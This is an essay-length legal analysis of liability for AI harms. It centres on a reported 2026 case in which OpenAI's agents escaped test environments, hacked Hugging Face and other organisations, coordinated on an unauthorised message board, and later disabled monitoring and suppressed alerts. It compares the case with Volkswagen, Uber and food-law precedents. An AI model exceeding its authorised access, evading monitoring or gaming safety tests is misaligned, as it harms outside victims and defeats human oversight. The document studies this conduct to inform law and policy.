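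The company's report of 26 August dated the behaviour behind the attack to May. The most damaging part, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), is that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That admission would help anyone suing for negligence, because a court will probably find a precaution reasonable if the defendant's own experts wanted it. Recklessness depends on whether OpenAI missed the warnings or saw them and failed to act. An employee who never saw a warning was at most negligent, but one who read it and ran the next test anyway may have been reckless.

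OpenAI also invited outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) drew on six days at OpenAI's premises and found that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. This excluded the weeks when the warning signs appeared, so the public has to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of its precautions.

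### Why criminal law fits badly

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. It does not require malice, so a student who breaks into a school's server to copy exam answers is guilty even if the server still works afterwards. For the same reason, it would not be a defence that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026). However, prosecutors need a person who intended the access, and an AI agent is not a person in law.

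Vicarious liability does not solve this, because it requires an offence by an employee. An AI agent is also not an agent in the legal sense, which means a person who acts on another's behalf. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a leading 2006 summary of American agency law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. English law has the same gap, because its test for corporate crime requires a guilty senior manager.

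If an AI agent is an instrument, the offender could be whoever used it. American federal law treats people who wilfully cause a criminal act as if they had performed it themselves. An engineer who deliberately directed the agents to attack Hugging Face would therefore be guilty, and a court would not need to decide what an AI agent is. But OpenAI's staff had given the agents a different task. KQED reported that the models had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company.

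To convict someone who approved the test, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that this person meant the agents to enter outside computers or knew that they would. They might rely on wilful blindness, which the US Supreme Court defined in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. A manager who learned in June that agents were probably reaching outside systems, told staff not to investigate, and approved the next test might meet that definition. A manager who knew only that the containment was imperfect would at worst be reckless, which is not enough. The statute's offence of recklessly causing damage also requires intentional access.

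Some commentators want to prosecute executives anyway. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, Baker (2026) argues that existing law is adequate and that state prosecutors should enforce it, since he does not trust the federal government to do so. He imagines an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes. Prosecutors would have a better case in that scenario, because manslaughter generally requires recklessness or gross negligence, not intent to kill.

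Baker's comparison with drunk driving is weaker. Legislatures have made drunk driving a crime, so the police can arrest a driver who has hit nobody. The general offence closest to careless AI testing is reckless endangerment, but it typically requires a danger of death or serious injury, which an attempt to copy test answers does not create. American courts can convict executives without proof that they knew of an offence, but only for certain regulatory crimes, such as selling adulterated food. Baker makes a good argument for a new statute, but he presents it as a reason to use existing ones.

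### A victim with no reason to sue

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and said in the same notice that it was working with Hugging Face on a response. Hugging Face did not sue. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, calls this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. He adds that Hugging Face may have recovered its losses privately, though outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

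A private settlement may be fair to the victim and still do little to deter other companies, especially if its terms are secret. How much this harm cost OpenAI depended partly on how much Hugging Face valued OpenAI's goodwill. A hospital or a power company would have had less reason to be accommodating and might have had much larger losses.

Hugging Face was one of many possible claimants. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that by early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents. Most of them probably lost too little to justify a lawsuit, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness. Some might never have learned who had entered their systems if OpenAI had not told them. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluding that the new state AI statutes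 arguably did not require anyone to report even the Hugging Face attack.

### The states step in

On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Altman, telling OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the hacking tests until it could show that it could run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The records included any recommendation for extra safeguards and the identity of everyone involved, which a prosecutor or claimant would need to find out whether a particular manager had overruled a warning. The letter warned of sanctions for destroying evidence if a lawsuit followed, though it was not a court order.

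In late August, Alabama's attorney general opened a consumer protection investigation into both OpenAI and Altman (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued it in San Francisco on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and assured the public that the tests were secure. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company and broke into foreign government databases holding health information. *California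 sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) identifies one target as an Australian government portal for health statistics, which an agent entered in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the figure sound worse than the evidence supports. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were losses of control reported by the company, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

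Bonta makes one claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public. Neither requires him to show that an AI agent committed a crime on OpenAI's behalf. Both fit the facts much better than a hacking charge, because people at OpenAI chose the test environment and the level of monitoring, and wrote the assurances that he calls misleading.

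The penalties may be small, depending on how the court counts violations. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, or $5,000 per violation in total. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly influence a company that spends heavily on every new model. If it counted misleading statements by the number of people who received them, the total could reach hundreds of millions of dollars, as Meta's penalties did in New Mexico. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations, but profits from an internal test of an unreleased model are hard to identify.

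An injunction would probably matter more. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring and other safeguards, and that the parties' exchange of evidence could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could keep that account from becoming public.

OpenAI replied, according to Myrow, that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI companies have found in their own systems. It denied stonewalling and said it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic did find three previously unnoticed intrusions when it reviewed its own tests after the attack, and Meta made a similar disclosure. But an industry-wide practice can still be negligent. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge behind the Hand formula, held tugboat owners liable for not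 carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. Each new incident also weakens OpenAI's reply, because a developer that knows its competitors' agents have escaped cannot easily call the next escape unforeseeable.

The dispute over stonewalling is relevant to the problem Arlen identified, that a company's monitoring produces evidence against it. California built part of its case on incidents that OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily, so another company might decide to monitor less carefully or publish less. California addresses this by also accusing OpenAI of withholding information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state says it received little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If the court punishes OpenAI for the incidents it disclosed but not for withholding information, it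 will encourage companies to conceal incidents.

### No executive among the defendants

California sued OpenAI Group, the operating company, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. Unlike Florida, it did not name Altman or any other individual, although it listed 100 unidentified "Does" whom it could name later. Bonta can obtain an order against the company without suing an individual, and leaving Altman out avoids a long argument about what he personally decided.

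The complaint blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Even if that is true, it does not identify a person who could be made to pay damages or sent to prison, and OpenAI's shareholders will bear most of any penalty. The personal participation rule could support a claim against a manager who ordered an unsafe test, but the state would have to prove who ordered it and what that person knew. Evidence from the current suit might supply those facts.

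Arizona is the state that has openly considered criminal law. On 18 November, its attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced an investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies that she did not name. She described its subject as the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026), so it is not primarily about Hugging Face. She had charged nobody when she announced it. Prosecutors there may also struggle to find a person with the necessary intent, although banks have more reason than Hugging Face to press for a prosecution.

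### The suit to halt development

A few days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations asked the same court for a far more drastic remedy, an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs say that these companies "must be stopped" because they have no realistic plan to prevent the harm their systems cause. The plaintiffs are not seeking damages.

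Much of their evidence comes from statements by the companies and executives themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, the threat of damages cannot be enough to deter such an incident, which is a good argument for stopping dangerous work in advance.

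It is not yet a legal ground for stopping all of it. The executives' remarks show that they knew of a danger, which would help to prove recklessness, but the plaintiffs still have to identify a business practice that is unlawful or unfair now. They also need standing. Since 2004 California has required private plaintiffs under this law, though not the attorney general, to have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter the practice, so the plaintiffs may have standing. A general halt still looks unlikely, because a judge who finds the testing unsafe can order specific safeguards without stopping the rest of the companies' research.

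### Treating the AI's conduct as the company's

According to Slabe, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes changing the rule of attribution so that an AI system's conduct counts as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. The law would in effect treat the AI as an employee, and existing corporate criminal law would apply.

This rule does not fit the attack on Hugging Face well. California's complaint is that OpenAI lost control of its agents, though a court could answer that control means the power to train, launch and shut down a system, which OpenAI had all along. It is harder to show that OpenAI benefited, because stealing the answers to a test makes its results worthless, and the agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. The rule works better for a sales or trading agent that breaks the law and makes money for its owner.

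Slabe first objects that, under the proposal, a company would be equally guilty whether its safeguards were good or bad. The same is already true when human employees of American companies commit crimes, and good compliance mainly earns the company a lighter sentence. His objection about intent is more serious. Diamantis would infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which Slabe thinks would be difficult to prove. More than 80 losses of control might form such a pattern, but a prosecutor would need detailed records of each, which the company holds.

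### A duty to prevent harm

Slabe would instead create a new offence, modelled on the British offence of failure to prevent fraud, under which the organisation must prove that its procedures were reasonable. The two elements of his offence would be that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so a company could be liable even if it had never released the model.

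The company could then defend itself by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe describes the result as a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed. He rejects criminal liability without fault because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses and discourage useful work. He is more sympathetic to strict liability for compensation.

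British prosecutors must still prove that a person committed fraud, while Slabe's proposed offence requires only proof of harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty mind, but the statute would have to define harm very carefully. For example, an AI system that helps one shop to undercut another can cause large losses without any wrongdoing. A sensible statute would list particular kinds of harm, such as injury, property damage and unauthorised access to computers.

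If the offence had existed in July, access to five datasets might not have been serious enough to meet its threshold. If it was, OpenAI would have struggled to establish the defence, because it had missed warning signs and neglected monitoring that its own researchers thought important. Slabe's wording also would not clearly make a company liable if it deployed a model that another company developed, or if it developed a model that a customer deployed.

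Moving the burden of proof could change how companies behave before any harm occurs. In the earlier example of the $50 million safeguard, the harm is $4 billion and has a 3% chance of happening without the safeguard. If the fine equaled the harm, and prosecutors had to prove carelessness and succeeded 30% of the time, the expected fine would be $36 million and the company would skip the safeguard. If reversing the burden raised the conviction rate to 60%, the expected fine would be $72 million, and a company that could count on acquittal with the safeguard in place would buy it. The company would also have reason to keep good records of its precautions, because staying silent in court would no longer help it.

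American defendants would challenge this on constitutional grounds, since the prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. But the Supreme Court held in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) that a state may make a defendant prove a separate defence, and a carefully drafted statute could rely on that. Uncertainty about what counts as reasonable is a bigger practical problem. Slabe says a responsible lab "would have little to worry about", which is optimistic while experts still disagree about how to contain a capable agent. Official guidance like the British government's on fraud would help.

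Slabe concedes that such offences rarely produce convictions but hopes they will still change industry practice. Any conviction would be against the company, though he expects its officers' careers and reputations to suffer. An executive who has already left with a valuable stake may not care much about that.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

In *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) reported on 1 October that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Because the bill is confined to hacking, it avoids the difficulty of defining harm in general, which Slabe's proposed offence faces. It would also cover a business that runs an agent built by someone else, which Slabe's offence might not.

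Any such law has to specify what the defendant must have known. Recklessness would be a workable middle course between requiring an intention to hack and requiring no fault. It would let prosecutors charge a manager who read a warning and ran the test anyway, but not a programmer who never saw it. Requiring intention would change little for companies that lose control of their tests, while requiring no fault would convict careful developers along with careless ones. American courts also usually presume that Congress wants proof of fault when the penalties are severe. Congress would also need to divide responsibility between developers and operators, although OpenAI was both in the July attack.

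### What OpenAI changed, and when

OpenAI made its first changes before any state had threatened it. By 29 July it was working with the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood, according to OpenAI (2026). The 15 attorneys general wrote to the company five days later. Its most expensive response came in mid-August, when it said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) places that announcement after the letter but before Alabama's investigation.

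In its report of 26 August, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents and committed to reporting them even when their significance was uncertain. Both came before California's subpoena and two months before its lawsuit.

The states' letter may have contributed to the slowdown, since it demanded that OpenAI stop the tests and threatened further action. But OpenAI had strong reasons to act without any legal threat, because the attack had compromised its own systems and embarrassed it while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even without the letter, a well-advised company would have expected lawsuits from the day it learned of the attack. The sequence of events doesn't show which of these motives led to the slowdown. It offers even less evidence about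 the effect of personal liability, because nobody had sued or charged an OpenAI executive over the attack when the company made these changes.

The changes did not end the problem. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An executive who approves a similar test now will find it much harder to claim ignorance of the danger.

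## Volkswagen and Uber: engineers, managers and a test driver

Criminal cases against individuals over harmful software are rare, and two of the best documented involve cars. Volkswagen engineers wrote software that cheated emissions tests, and courts in the United States and Germany sentenced several engineers and managers to prison. In Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and only the driver whose job was to watch the road was convicted.

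### Software that recognised a test

Around 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market and realised that it could not meet the country's stricter emissions limits. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*, they wrote software, known as a defeat device, to cheat the official American test, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The software recognised this sequence and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars sometimes emitted 30 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

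James Liang, a Volkswagen employee since 1983, calibrated the software to recognise the tests. He moved to California in 2008 to help launch the cars. His colleagues certified the cars as compliant for each new model year, and he attended some of the meetings at which they lied to regulators. IAV, an outside engineering firm, also took part, according to the Justice Department's *IAV GmbH Sentenced to Pay $35 Million Criminal Fine*.

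The decision to cheat came from above Liang. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty, it admitted that some engineers had objected in 2006 and that a manager had told them to carry on and not get caught.

### How prosecutors proved knowledge

The software was strong evidence of intent, because emissions controls can fail by accident but code that checks for the exact speeds of a government test has hardly any innocent use. American law also bans defeat devices, so prosecutors did not have to argue about how much care was reasonable.

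Liang pleaded guilty in 2016 and helped investigators with their cases against Volkswagen and others. The company then admitted conspiracy, false statements to customs and obstruction of justice. The obstruction charge concerned the destruction of documents, according to the Justice Department. Destroying them suggested that employees knew how damaging the documents were.

Oliver Schmidt, who had managed Volkswagen's American environmental office, learned of the software only in the summer of 2015, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. That August, on instructions from management, he met regulators twice and tried to win approval for more diesel cars while hiding the real reason for their emissions. He received seven years in prison, the maximum for the two offences he admitted, and a $400,000 fine. Liang, who had worked on the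 scheme for about nine years, received less than half that prison term.

### Why following orders did not excuse Liang

Liang's lawyer told the court that he had followed orders to keep his job and support his family, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case* (2017). That motive is not a defense, because the crime consists of knowingly joining the conspiracy, for whatever reason. American law excuses some crimes committed under duress, but courts generally require a threat of death or serious injury, so the threat of dismissal is not enough.

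Judge Sean Cox called Liang "too loyal" to the company, which had paid the rent on his five-bedroom house. Carsales reported that Cox said walking away "would have been the right thing to do". Prosecutors had asked for 36 months in prison and a $20,000 fine because Liang had cooperated. Cox imposed 40 months and a $200,000 fine, and said he wanted to send a message to others, according to *VW engineer jailed for emissions scandal*.

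An engineer in Liang's position has a strong financial reason to comply with his employer. If refusing would cost him $300,000 in lost pay, and he would give up $2 million to stay out of prison, he gains by refusing only if he thinks the chance of conviction is above 15%. Volkswagen sold the cars for more than six years before regulators accused it, so he might well have thought the chance was lower. Polinsky and Shavell describe an employer's power over wages as a reason for employees to take care, but at Volkswagen that power discouraged employees from refusing to break the law.

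### How far up the punishment went

Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and to accept an independent monitor, PBS reported. The penalties came to more than $7,000 for each of the nearly 600,000 cars involved. The scandal has cost the company more than €33 billion in total, according to Euronews (2025). Shareholders bore most of that cost, including many who bought shares without knowing of the fraud.

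American prosecutors also indicted managers in Germany, including Richard Dorenkamp, who led the team behind the first of the engines. But Germany does not normally extradite its citizens, and Green Car Reports observed that Liang's sentence made it even less likely that the managers would return to the United States. The FBI could arrest Schmidt because he was in Florida.

In 2018 US prosecutors indicted Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, alleging that he had learned of the cheating and agreed to keep concealing it. He denied wrongdoing and stayed in Germany, where prosecutors charged him with fraud in 2019. His German trial opened in September 2024, but the court halted it within weeks, after he had an accident at home.

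A court in Braunschweig convicted four other managers in May 2025, nearly ten years after the scandal broke. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that Jens Hadler, who had led diesel development, was sentenced to four and a half years, and the engineer Hanno Jelden to two years and seven months. Heinz-Jakob Neusser, the most senior of the four, received a suspended sentence of 15 months, according to AFP's *Four Ex-VW Managers Found Guilty Over 'Dieselgate'* (2025). The fourth manager's sentence was also suspended.

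One former chief executive in the Volkswagen group, Rupert Stadler of Audi, was convicted. In 2023 a Munich court gave him a suspended sentence after he confessed, under a deal, to letting sales of suspect cars continue. The people who went to prison, or were sentenced to it, ranked below him.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel of the car, a modified Volvo, and her job was to take over in an emergency.

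The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

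The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second, because false alarms could cause dangerous manoeuvres, and to rely on the driver in the meantime, but it did not alert her when the delay began. The system would brake hard only if that could still prevent a crash, not merely to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. Simulations by Volvo suggested that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

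Uber's self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

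Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed a warning to the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, and six other executives and lawyers. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that the backup drivers were poorly trained, according to The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. He also proposed putting a second person back in each car, as Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported.

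### Why only the driver was convicted

The county prosecutors in Phoenix had worked with Uber before, so they asked another county's attorney, Sheila Polk, to decide whether to bring charges. Polk (2019) replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons.

Arizona law may explain why Polk did not charge Uber. For most serious crimes, it makes a company guilty only if its directors or a senior manager committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the offence, which is narrower than the federal rule. Watching a phone at the wheel was against Uber's policy, so nobody senior had authorised it. It is harder to say whether they had recklessly tolerated dangerous testing. Polk should have explained why Miller's email, which had been public for nearly three months when she wrote her letter, did not change her conclusion.

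The case then went back to the Phoenix prosecutors, who charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). A prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages while a television show played on a second phone, and that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out alone.

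Meyer (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's braking switched on and used cameras that alerted a driver who looked away. Polk had not yet cleared the company, so fear of prosecution may have contributed to these changes. But Arizona's governor had also suspended Uber's tests, and few places would have accepted the old safety arrangements after a death.

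### Elish's moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

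Vasquez's case fits much of this argument. Uber had removed the second crew member and disabled Volvo's automatic braking, and it barely supervised Vasquez. Her monitoring was the remaining precaution, and she was the only person punished when it failed.

The test driver could have braked at any moment, however, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash. Video showed her looking down for nearly a third of the trip. Prosecutors had good grounds to blame her, but blaming only her is much harder to defend.

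Punishing Vasquez can also achieve only so much, because research that the NTSB reviewed found that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems and tend to miss more failures when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times. The prospect of prison may stop a driver from starting a television show, but it will not keep anyone alert through hours when nothing happens. A second person in the car would probably do more to keep the driver attentive.

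Elish's argument explains little about the Volkswagen case. Liang knew what the software was for and helped make it work, and the managers Schmidt and Hadler received longer sentences than he did.

### Why prosecutors got further at Volkswagen

Volkswagen lied to regulators about a specific legal requirement for years. Many employees had to know about the lie to maintain it, and any of them might later testify. Uber's managers instead made a series of risky choices, most of them for engineering or business reasons. Federal standards did not require the automatic braking they switched off, and Arizona had no safety review for test programmes. To convict the managers, prosecutors would have had to show that these choices were reckless or grossly careless. They had a video and a clear rule against phones to support their case against Vasquez, the test driver.

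Liang could also offer evidence about his colleagues and superiors in return for leniency. Vasquez could describe her training and her shifts, but she had not taken part in the decisions about braking or staffing. Once Polk had cleared the company, prosecutors had less reason to want Vasquez's help. Such deals work only if defendants can rely on getting leniency, and Cox weakened the next engineer's incentive to cooperate when he gave Liang a harsher sentence than prosecutors had requested.

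### What this means for people who build AI

A researcher who trains a capable model commits no crime merely because someone later misuses it. The closest parallel to Liang would be a researcher who trained a model to recognise safety tests and behave better during them so that the company could mislead a regulator. But models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so the model's behaviour would be much weaker evidence of intent than Volkswagen's code was, and prosecutors would need emails or witnesses. A researcher who found the problem by accident and then helped to hide it from a regulator would be in much the same position as Schmidt.

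The Uber engineers who disabled Volvo's automatic braking faced no charges, which suggests that removing a safeguard carries little criminal risk if the engineers have a technical reason and no rule forbids it. OpenAI's staff likewise had a reason to reduce their models' safeguards before the hacking tests of July 2026. After a death, an engineer would be more likely to face prosecution if messages showed he knew that no other safeguard would contain the system. A record of what replaced the safeguard would be a good defence.

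A manager who signs a release is easier to prosecute, because the signature shows who made the decision. If the manager knowingly gives a regulator false test results, the lie can be a crime even if the product harms nobody. If the results are accurate but the decision is poor, prosecutors will usually need to show that it led to a serious injury. They will usually also need evidence that the manager ignored a known danger, except for the few regulatory crimes that require no proof of knowledge. An unanswered email like Miller's could provide much of that evidence.

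### Employees who report or refuse

Cox's advice to walk away is easier to follow if the law protects people who do. California bars employers from punishing employees who report a suspected violation of the law or refuse to take part in one. Liang worked in California from 2008 and could have used this protection, because the cheating was plainly illegal. The protection would be much less useful to an engineer who refused to send out a test car with one driver, since using one driver was lawful.

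California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap. It protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks at frontier developers if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. But the danger must arise from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A warning like Miller's, about cars that might kill individual pedestrians, would probably not qualify. The Act's protection is also clearer for people who report a danger than for people who refuse to work on the dangerous system. The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of that Act.

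This kind of protection makes the threat of punishment more effective. If it reduced the cost of refusing from $300,000 to $100,000, the engineer in the earlier example would gain by refusing whenever the chance of conviction exceeded 5% rather than 15%. The protection is unlikely to eliminate the cost, because a dismissed employee may wait years for compensation and struggle to find another job in the same industry.

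## Food company presidents: conviction without proof of knowledge

To convict Uber's managers over the death in Tempe, prosecutors would have had to show that they were reckless or grossly careless. American food and drug law requires much less proof. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive who had the power to prevent certain offences, even if the executive did not know about them. The offences are mostly misdemeanours, which carry at most a year in prison.

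### Dotterweich's drug shipments

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs. They did not claim that he knew about the shipments. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich on three counts. According to the FDA's *Adulteration and misbranding of digitalis tablets*, the judge fined him $500 on each count, suspended two of the fines and put him on probation.

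An appeals court overturned the president's conviction because it thought only the company could commit the offence, unless the company was a mere front for him. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company acts only through individuals, and that penalties on companies alone would amount to a licence fee for illegal business. He concluded that anyone with "a responsible share" in the shipment was guilty. He admitted that this could be hard on an executive who had no idea anything was wrong, but reasoned that executives, unlike the public, can at least find out what the company is shipping.

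Frankfurter refused to define who has a responsible share and left the question to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that the Act never mentioned corporate officers. He thought Congress had to give clear warning if it wanted to punish people who had neither taken part in an offence nor known of it.

### Park's warehouses

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 FDA inspectors found rodent droppings throughout the basement of a Baltimore warehouse and a gnawed hole in a bale of lime Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. When the inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found contaminated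 food.

Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the second letter, he had consulted the vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already investigating. Park did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. Many presidents of large companies would have done the same. But he conceded under cross-examination that almost the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities, and that the Baltimore problem showed the system was not working perfectly. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each count.

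The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three in *United States v. Park* (1975). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that once prosecutors have shown a violation, they must prove that the executive's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent it or correct it promptly, and that the executive failed to do so. They don't have to prove that the executive knew about the violation or took part in it. A job title alone is not enough, although a chief executive's authority usually covers almost everything the company does.

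An executive can argue in his defence that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. He has to produce some evidence, but the prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. Park's lawyers never asked the judge to explain this defence to the jury. Burger doubted its strength because, even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, Park could still deal promptly with basic sanitation in 16 warehouses.

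Burger also approved the use of the Philadelphia letter as evidence. The letter showed that Park had reason to distrust the people and procedures he was relying on, though not that he knew about the rodents in Baltimore. An executive who delegated the work therefore has a much weaker excuse for a second failure than for a first.

Justice Potter Stewart agreed with most of this but still dissented. He thought Burger had described negligence, but that the trial judge had never told the jurors to look for negligence. The judge had asked them only whether Park had a "responsible relationship" to the problem. Stewart considered this circular, because the judge was telling jurors to convict Park if they thought he should be held accountable. He warned that equally vague instructions could one day send someone to prison, for up to a year on a first offence and three years on a second.

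### Three months in prison for the DeCosters

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Starting in 2006, some tests of the hens and barns found salmonella, and positive results became more frequent. Yet before July 2010 the company tested its eggs only once, after an outbreak at a restaurant that bought them, and that test found no salmonella. In 2010 contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill, by a federal estimate. FDA inspectors then found live rodents in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters.

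Quality Egg pleaded guilty to several crimes, including bribing an inspector. Father and son each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers. The government conceded that it had found nobody at the company who knew the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge still fined each man $100,000 and sentenced him to three months in prison. He called their safety procedures "egregious" and found that both men knew employees had deceived and bribed inspectors.

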